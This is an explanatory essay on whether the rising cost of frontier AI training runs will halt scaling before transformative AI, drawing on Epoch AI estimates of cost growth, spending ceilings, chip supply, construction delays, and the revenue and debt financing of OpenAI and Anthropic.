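# Do rising training costs cap AI scaling before transformative AI?

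## The objection and how to measure the cost of a training run

Developers train a large AI model by running software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the data. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the cost has risen several-fold a year for about a decade. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's *training compute* is the number of FLOP used to train it. *Scaling* means increasing training compute from one generation of models to the next, which has been a main source of better performance. A *frontier model* is one of the most compute-intensive models at the time of its release.

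*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people doubt that scaling can reach it, on grounds of money alone. Their objection runs:

1. Transformative AI needs far more training compute than present models use.
2. The cost of that compute is growing faster than the money available to pay for it.
3. So scaling will stall before transformative AI arrives.

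Nobody yet knows how much compute transformative AI would require. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, says in its 2025 report *AI in 2030* that it is unclear how much more scaling human-level general intelligence would take and whether it would also require new algorithms. If better methods at today's scale were enough, the objection would fail regardless of how much a training run cost.

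The claim about money has stronger support. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers will struggle to raise the capital for further growth unless investors expect the returns to justify it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares the actual growth of training compute with the growth that would maximise a developer's profit. Under most of the model's assumptions, the actual pace is too fast, and it pays only if buyers' willingness to pay for extra quality barely declines. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI chips over the next few years, but after that, continued scaling "would require an economic transformation".

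"Stall" could mean that scaling slows or that it stops. A ceiling on spending only slows it, because chips get cheaper for a given amount of computing power. A developer with a flat budget could still train a larger model each year, though model size would grow more slowly than if the budget were rising. For scaling to stop, chips would also have to stop improving, or investors would have to withdraw money they now supply. A slowdown delays transformative AI, perhaps by a long time, but doesn't support the conclusion that scaling will never produce it unless the slowdown is so severe that scaling has effectively stopped.

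### How to price a run

Developers seldom publish what their training runs cost. The fullest attempt to estimate these costs is the study behind that 2024 warning, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford. From a database of notable models, they selected the 41 that were published between October 2015 and December 2023 and ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. For each model, they estimated the chip-hours of the final training run (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

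The difficulty is that chips outlive the run. A developer who has finished training one model uses the same machines for the next, so charging the whole purchase to a single model would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charged only the value that the hardware lost while the run lasted, which is the *amortised cost*. In their model hardware loses value because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, and they set the rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The calculation has two steps:

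> value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)
>
> amortised cost ≈ value at start per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours. Multiplying the rate of decline, 0.14, by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 0.32, the fraction of value lost per year. Treating the loss as a straight line slightly overstates it, but the difference is small for runs of a few months. The purchase price covers the chip, its share of the server, and about 23% on top for the network that links the servers.

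Energy cost is calculated separately, by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws, an overhead factor for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity. The paper estimates that fraction at 75% for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. Its overhead factor is 1.1 for the largest technology companies' data centres and 1.25 for others.

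An invented example shows how far the amortised cost can fall below the purchase price. Suppose a developer bought 10,000 chips a year ago for $30,000 each, including servers and network, and now uses them for a 90-day run. The chips cost $300 million and are now worth about $217 million. Ninety days is 0.247 years, so at a depreciation rate of 0.32 a year, the amortised cost is 217 × 0.247 × 0.32, or about $17 million. Suppose also that each chip, with its share of the server, is rated at 1.3 kilowatts and that power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The run then uses about 23 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which adds less than $2 million.

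As a check, the paper also estimates what the runs would have cost if the developers had rented all their hardware, by multiplying chip-hours by historical cloud prices. This simpler method gives costs about twice as high on average. The paper treats the amortised figure as the better estimate for frontier models, since large developers mostly own their hardware or rent it privately on better terms than the list price.

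### What the estimates show

Both methods give nearly the same growth rate.

| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
| The same, without Google's own chips | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Cloud rental price | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x |

Costs grow faster when the sample excludes models trained on TPUs, the processors Google designs for itself. Google does not sell TPUs, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost at roughly $5,000 apiece, the midpoint between what a TPU probably costs to make and what an Nvidia chip of equal performance would sell for. An error in that estimate would affect nearly half the sample. But some of the savings are real, because Google does not pay another company's margin on its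 processors. In Epoch AI's table of model costs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more than twice the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 but cost $30 million, against $40 million for GPT-4. For a developer that has to buy from Nvidia, the faster rate of about 3x a year may be the better guide.

By the paper's estimate, the true amortised cost of a GPU-trained model could be three or four times higher or lower than the figure given, and that of a TPU-trained model five times higher or lower. The method could be tested on very few models. One was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. Its training logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, whereas the amortised method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million, so the cost estimates may well be too low. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that affects every model's cost by the same factor doesn't change it. It also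 barely changed with different depreciation rates or assumed start dates, or with the top three, five or twenty models in place of the top ten.

If costs grow 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a training run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. This forecast became the study's best-known result, but across the interval for the growth rate it ranges from a little under $600 million (at 2.0x a year) to about $2.3 billion (at 2.9x).

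"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" also estimates the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of researchers and engineers. With company shares counted as pay, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy at most 6%. The staff estimates rest on rough guesses about how much of each listed contributor's time went into the model, and the one for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, is probably too high. Even so, a large part of the money goes to people, and cheaper chips would not reduce that part.

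### Which cost answers which question

Training GPT-4 cost $40 million by the amortised measure, but the hardware used to train it cost $800 million to buy. People can therefore cite the larger figure to argue that AI is about to become unaffordable, or the smaller one to argue that it is still cheap.

The amortised cost belongs in questions about the economics of a model: whether what it earns covers what went into making it. The *acquisition cost*, the full price of the hardware, measures the barrier to entry. A newcomer with $40 million could not have trained GPT-4 on machines it owned, because nobody sells a twentieth of a cluster's life. (Renting is the way round this, but then somebody else has to have put up the $800 million.)

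These two costs can grow at different rates. Training runs lengthened by about 1.2x a year over the period, so developers used up a larger share of each cluster on each model, and amortised cost rose faster than spending on hardware. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a run grew 2.5x a year and the cost of buying a cluster 1.9x. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs also grew 2.5x a year. Dividing their 2.4x growth in amortised cost by the lengthening of runs would give 2x, and they attribute the difference to the different set of models for which they had purchase data. Runs may have stopped lengthening. Developers have reason to avoid very long runs, since a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods, and by 2025 frontier runs had reportedly settled at around two months. If they stay there, the growth in compute that used to come from longer runs will have to come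 from buying more or better chips.

Investors fund whole companies rather than single runs or clusters. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other such work. The total was therefore about ten times the cost of the final runs. The 2024 study put total compute for a model at only 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, partly because it counted only work towards that particular model. Companies also have to pay for the compute that serves customers. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Whether the available money is enough depends far more on total bills of this kind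 than on the price of any one run.

The figures in the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues all exclude the costs of data-centre buildings, the people who run and maintain them, acquiring training data, and interest on loans taken out to buy the chips. The true cost is therefore higher than the estimate. The study would also understate the growth rate if these costs have grown faster than spending on chips, but it has no data on that. Interest is the most important of these costs to track, because it adds most to the expenses of developers that buy hardware with borrowed money.

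### The rates in late 2026

Epoch AI keeps a running account of these trends. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives three rates that bear on the objection:

- training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020;
- training costs are rising 3.5x a year;
- chip *price-performance*, the computing power that a dollar buys, has grown 1.49x a year since 2023.

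Chip price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. At the average rate, a fixed budget buys about 50% more computing power each year. If spending stopped growing, scaling would continue at that rate through hardware progress alone.

The three rates are consistent. If compute grows 5x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much compute as the year before, spending has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4x a year. Using the slower rate of chip improvement from the older 2024 study gives 3.6x. Epoch AI publishes its 3.5x figure without a derivation, but it falls between these two results. The 90% interval for compute growth runs from 4x to 6x, so the estimate of cost growth can't be much more precise than "roughly three to four".

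The 2.4x and 3.5x rates measure the same quantity, but they start in different years and apparently use different samples. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to frontier AI, takes both rates from Epoch AI and describes each as growth in the amortised hardware and energy cost of the final run, 2.4x since 2016 and 3.5x since 2020. The 5x trend in compute follows the top five language models, whereas the 2024 study, which Epoch AI helped to produce, used the top ten models of any kind. In the early years, these included systems for playing games and recognising images.

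Some of those early systems were expensive. Epoch AI's cost table lists AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, at $600,000, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, at $4 million in 2019. GPT-3 cost only $2 million in 2020. A trend line that begins with the game-playing systems therefore starts higher and rises more slowly. Costs rose by an average of 2.4x a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the most expensive model in the table, compared with 2.9x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. These estimates are crude because each uses only two models, but they show how much the choice of starting model can change the growth rate.

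Neither rate is wrong, but 3.5x a year seems more relevant for projecting the cost of language models over the next few years because it describes the systems that developers are now scaling. However, it rests on a shorter record. Over three years, the cost of a run would grow 14-fold at 2.4x a year and 43-fold at 3.5x.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the most expensive single run with a published estimate. Epoch AI put it at $490 million, for 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch based this on known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up, so it too could be far off. If the estimate is right, the cost falls between the two trends. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4x a year would have reached about $300 million by July 2025, and growth of 3.5x a year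 about $730 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected a much higher cost even sooner, saying in April 2024 that a single run that year would cost close to $1 billion.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's data, shows the most expensive known run as of July 2026 at about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If costs had kept growing from Grok 4 at either rate, some developer would have passed $1 billion for a single run in the first half of 2026, months earlier than Cottier and colleagues forecast. No published estimate yet shows whether any developer did.

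## How far the bill can grow before it reaches a ceiling

To project when spending on training must stop growing so fast, one needs a starting cost, a growth rate and a *spending ceiling*, the level at which outlay on AI can no longer grow faster than the economy or the funds open to AI companies. The time left is

> years to the ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ starting cost) ÷ ln(growth per year)

The ceiling is a matter of judgement, and forecasters have estimated it from the largest technical projects of the past. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites the Manhattan Project, whose three-year cost was nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945, and NASA, whose budget peaked at about 0.55% of US GDP in 1966. A limit of 1% of world output, about $1.2 trillion, is more generous than either.

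Cottier and colleagues forecast that a training run will cost $1 billion at the start of 2027. The cost would then have to grow 1,200-fold to reach the ceiling, which would take 8.1 years at 2.4x a year or 5.7 years at 3.5x. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times as much to buy as the amortised cost of the training run, so $20 billion is a fair guess for the hardware behind a $1 billion run.

| Cost | Start of 2027 | Growth per year | Reaches $200 billion | Reaches $1.2 trillion | Reaches $2.4 trillion |
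|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of a run | $1 billion | 2.4x | 2033 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Amortised cost of a run | $1 billion | 3.5x | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $20 billion | 1.9x | 2030 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $20 billion | 2.4x | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $20 billion | 3.5x | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 |

The date the bill reaches the ceiling depends more on the bill's growth rate than on the ceiling's height. Doubling the ceiling to 2% of world output delays that date by about ten months if the bill grows 2.4x a year, or seven if it grows 3.5x. Halving the starting cost, to roughly what Grok 4 cost, has the same effect. World output growth of 3% a year also raises the ceiling, but this delays the date by less than four months.

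A cluster's purchase price is not directly comparable with a year's output, because the owner pays it off over several years. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a $1.2 trillion cluster would lose about $330 billion of value in its first year, or less than 0.3% of world output. Someone still has to raise the full $1.2 trillion before the cluster earns anything.

A developer's total compute spending would reach the ceiling sooner than the cost of any single training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If that spending kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would spend about $1.35 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and that this is growing 4x a year.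 At that rate, Anthropic's spending would pass $1.2 trillion a year at about the same time.

### Earlier projections and what happened

Earlier forecasts estimated when training costs would reach a ceiling, and some of those dates have passed. Carey started from an OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly 11-fold a year. Computing power was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, then the largest experiment, at roughly $10 million including preliminary work. At that pace, the cost would reach $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might delay the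 limit to ten years.

The trend therefore implied a $20 billion experiment between early 2022 and early 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost far less than that, even counting the full purchase price of its hardware. The trend did not outlast Carey's dates, which were meant as upper bounds, but developers stopped following it long before they had spent as much as Carey thought they could.

Carey had also asked when the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The median estimate of that compute is about 6e26 FLOP (a 6 followed by 26 zeros), which the trend would have reached by early 2022. The trend broke and growth slowed, but Grok 4 came close to that level in July 2025, about three and a half years later, with about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

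In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend and priced it at Google's cloud rates. They started from the trend line, although real models had already fallen behind it. By the end of 2021 the line implied a run costing over $450 million, whereas GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million at the same prices. The projected cost passed $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the projected cost would still pass GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and perhaps already had.

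They were right about that. In 2022 Epoch AI found that training compute had been doubling about every six months since the start of the deep-learning era, or growing 4x a year rather than 11x. By June 2026, no known training run had cost even $1 billion, let alone as much as US GDP.

But Lohn and Musser also wrongly inferred from their projection that the field would have to turn partly away from ever more compute, towards better algorithms and narrower applications. They estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 4e25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. Fourteen months after their paper, OpenAI released GPT-4, which probably used about half that much compute, and the training compute of frontier language models has kept growing 5x a year.

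This kind of projection can show that a growth rate must fall by some date, but not how far it will fall. A drop from 11x a year to 4x or 5x still left room for enormous growth. Growth could also slow earlier, so costs may stop rising before they reach 1% of world output, the level projected for 2030 to 2035.

AI companies have overestimated the pace too. In August 2023, Dario Amodei suggested that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (Fortune, 2024). The most expensive known training run of 2025 cost about a twentieth of that, although he may have meant the cost of the hardware rather than the run.

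### Whether a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4 is feasible

In 2024 Epoch AI took up the question from the side of physical supply, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* The largest runs then used about 5e25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at 4x a year would take them to 2e29, about 10,000 times GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

- Power: a single campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A network of data centres across the United States, drawing 2 to 45 gigawatts, could support 2e28 to 2e30.
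- Chips: manufacturers could supply one developer with the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million of Nvidia's H100 chips for training, enough for 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.
- Data: text, images, video and audio together might yield 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, the small units into which developers cut their data. That would allow 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.
- Latency: each step of training has to wait for the one before it, so only so many steps fit into a run of a given length. On present designs the limit is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

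Epoch concluded that 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would most likely be the first constraint to bind, followed by chips. The uncertainty is warranted because the low ends of the estimates for power, chips and data all fall short of 2e29. Grok 4 was ahead of the projected path when it appeared. One year of 4x growth would have given 2e26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used more than twice that.

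The hardware for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, an estimate that later prices support. Epoch AI calculates that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. In 2026 it put the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion. However, the 6-gigawatt figure assumes that runs become three times as long as the 72 days Meta took to train Llama 3.1. If runs stay at about two months, the same compute would need around 17 gigawatts and cost more than $600 billion.

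Epoch argues that investors might pay this much because employers worldwide spend about $60 trillion a year on labour. If AI could substitute for workers, Epoch reasons, it would make sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that spending. If AI took over 1% of the world's paid work and its developers earned half the wages it replaced, they would take in $300 billion a year, enough to buy the 6-gigawatt cluster in the first year, before running costs. But investors have to pay for the cluster before they know whether the model trained on it can do the work. Competition between developers could also push the price of AI labour far below human wages, in which case most of the gain would go to customers.

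Epoch AI left a full analysis of investment decisions out of scope, but it said investors would be persuaded if models such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion within a year of release. It later estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown 3.4x a year since passing $1 billion in the summer of 2023. On that trend, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have been about $12 billion when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company would have taken in about $23 billion over the following twelve months. Growth may have slowed, but anything above roughly 2.6x a year would have been enough, so OpenAI probably reached $20 billion. Nobody can say how much of that revenue came from GPT-5 itself, because OpenAI released newer models within the same year.

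The test is also less informative than Epoch intended, because GPT-5 was smaller than people expected. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Investors learned that AI products can earn a great deal, but they learned less about whether a model trained with 100 times the compute would earn back its cost.

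*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, gives a more definite investment projection. It projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP on clusters costing about $200 billion, and that the amortised cost of a single model will be billions of dollars. The cluster figure matches the table's slowest row for hardware, where the purchase price grows 1.9x a year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. Here Epoch did discuss who would pay. It found that developers' revenue had been growing 2x to 3x a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and that companies' spending plans already covered the next generation of clusters, to 2028. The projection is therefore reasonably secure for the next two years, but for 2029 and 2030 it depends on revenue growth continuing at a scale where few companies have sustained it.

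### Outgrowing the rest of the industry

A leading developer can increase its compute faster than the world makes chips, as long as other people are using most of them. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that this source of growth will run out within a few years:

1. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation worldwide.
2. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 4x a year, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025.
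3. Two companies can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of it. If they start with 20% and quadruple each year while the total triples, they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.
4. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as everybody's. To keep it growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its *capital expenditure* (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, every year, even allowing for better chips. It would start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.
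5. Only an economy that AI was already accelerating dramatically could support that.

Newer figures suggest that there is, if anything, less room to grow. In September Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The world had 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on how long buyers take to install their chips, so the two companies' share was between 18% and 24%. Growth in new supply has also slowed. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter was growing 2.5x a year. If the world's total grows at that rate and the two companies still quadruple their computing power each year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years instead of five.

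The capex step is the strongest part of the argument. With chip price-performance improving 1.49x a year, growing compute 4x a year requires capex to grow about 2.7x a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Actual growth is far slower. The largest cloud companies have been raising capex by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) records a rise from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 50% a year. Total AI capex has come close to 1% of world output, a level earlier forecasters would have taken for a ceiling. That makes 1% look too low as a hard limit, but spending already near that level has little room to keep doubling for several more years.

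Training runs could grow faster than a developer's total compute for a while. Epoch estimated in *AI in 2030* that a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. Final runs also use only a small part of a developer's own research compute, so the developer could put much more of its hardware into one run. It would have to give up experiments or capacity that now serves paying customers, and it could make this switch only once. Josh You does not expect progress to stall abruptly in 2029, since even if capital spending stayed flat, it would keep adding to the stock of chips for years.

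### Waiting for construction

Money also takes time to turn into computing power, and larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this delay would slow scaling even if investors remained willing. Few of them will commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each decision has to wait for the previous project to finish, and the wait grows with the scale of the investment:

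| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
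| $300 billion | Pay for a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. But Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the cluster until about 2035.

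The five-year delay is more doubtful than the mechanism. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, so a one-year delay per step would add less than two years if the delays did not accumulate from one investment to the next. They accumulate only if investors wait for results. Investors might not wait if benchmarks or early sales let them predict returns before a project is finished, or if a government paid for everything up front. Builders can also move faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch also acknowledged that the effect per tenfold step might be half as large as it estimated.

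So far the slowdown has not shown up in the leading companies' spending. OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2026, well above the 2.2x growth that Epoch AI had extrapolated, and Epoch's November figures put the building time of a gigawatt data centre at about two years, the short end of the 2025 estimate. This may be partly because developers can rent what others have already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, without having to wait for construction. Renting avoids the delay only while the leading developers have room to expand within the world's existing AI compute, and Josh You expects that room to run out. Once they use most of that compute, they will have to wait for new data centres, and eventually for new chip factories, each time they want to expand.

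## Whether revenue and investors can pay for the next scale-up

Whether developers can find the money for their next data centres comes down to three questions:

1. Does their revenue grow faster than their spending on compute?
2. Where revenue falls short, will lenders cover the gap?
3. Are investors across the industry still willing to put in more each year?

### Revenue against the compute bill

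AI companies usually report *annualised revenue*, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion during 2024, more than quadrupled to $30 billion during 2025, and grew another 3.5x to $105 billion by August 2026.

When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its share of the sale as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, though it affects comparisons of growth rates less than comparisons of total revenue.

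Compute spending has grown more slowly, at about 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for the whole of 2023 at $433 million, less than a twentieth of what the company now spends in a quarter. Set against revenue, the bill has shrunk:

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute bill | Compute per dollar of revenue |
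|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $1.51 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.60 |

Epoch AI estimated the 2025 figures from press reports. The 2026 revenue and the first-half compute bill come from Anthropic's prospectus. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports the revenue, and Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports the compute bill.

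The improvement stopped in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% on the previous quarter, which is still more than 4x a year, but it had grown 144% the quarter before. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter in seven. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports two main causes: $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, and short-term compute, which costs Anthropic much more than compute under its multi-year deals. Short-term agreements came to $5 billion, about half the quarter's compute bill, so renting compute to avoid waiting for construction is expensive. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Even without the donation charge, operating costs grew about as fast as revenue.

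(Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The company's convertible notes had risen in value along with the company.)

Most of Anthropic's compute bill goes on future models. According to Downing, less than a third of the first-half bill went on serving customers, and that amount was less than a fifth of revenue for those six months. Customers therefore pay several times what their compute costs, and the company spends the surplus on research. It could quite easily make a profit by scaling more slowly, but then costs would have limited scaling, as the objection claims.

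OpenAI is further from covering its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which means it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. The newsletter cites audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $21 billion at the start of 2026 and just over $40 billion in August. It would take in about $36 billion in 2026 if it kept growing at that pace, or about $33 billion if annualised revenue stayed at $40 billion from August. Fortune's December 2026 headline, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, suggests the lower figure is more likely. Both are well short of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

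Together, the two companies are still doing better than a year ago. In 2025 they took in less than $18 billion and spent about $24 billion on compute. In 2026 they should take in about $85 billion and spend about $80 billion on compute, assuming Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third. These rough sums exclude staff and all other costs. The companies may still have to borrow to cover a gap of this size, but that is a very different position from having costs that grow faster than revenue.

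Future bills are more worrying. Anthropic has signed agreements worth $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its present rate, and a total of $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030. Between those dates, the payments average about $116 billion a year. If compute kept taking just under 60% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $200 billion a year, roughly three times what it earns now. That is a lot for any company, but it requires much slower growth than tripling every year.

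Payments under the same contracts total $69.8 billion over the coming year, about 1.75 times Anthropic's current compute bill of $40 billion a year. That is well short of the present trend, and Anthropic would soon have to sign contracts for much more to keep quadrupling its spending.

Those payments also stay fixed if revenue falls. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and much of that revenue has no long-term contract behind it, as Rubio-Licht (2026) notes from the prospectus in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. If customers moved to a cheaper rival, Anthropic's income would fall within months. OpenAI's position looks even tighter. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion, nearly 19 times its annualised revenue in August, compared with about 13 times for Anthropic.

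You and Bye give a reason to expect slower growth. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold when ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived, then settled at 3x in 2024. The 2026 surge may likewise come from coding agents becoming good enough to pay for, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and it may fade unless models cross another such threshold. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. At 3x a year, the leading developers' revenue would match today's world economy in about six years. So within that time, either growth will slow or AI will reshape the economy before money runs out.

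### What lenders will cover

A developer can build more than it can currently afford if someone lends against its future payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

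The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. It works like this:

1. Investors, led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs, lend to a company that exists only for this deal. They release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive.
2. That company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
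4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then makes up what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The loans come in three parts, known as tranches, which differ in who gets paid first:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
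| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's promise is worth at most the 2.75-point gap between A2 and B to a lender, since A2 lenders also get their money back first. On $24 billion, that gap comes to $660 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's present revenue, which Anthropic could afford. Lenders supplied $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's promise to pay, but the deal doesn't show whether they would have supplied the whole $34.5 billion that way, at 8.5% or any higher rate.

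The remaining $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data-centre sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a separate company borrows to build the data centre and leases the finished space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even so, the loans for one site, Lake Mariner, carry 7.75% interest, and Epoch AI suspects that lenders charged extra for the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

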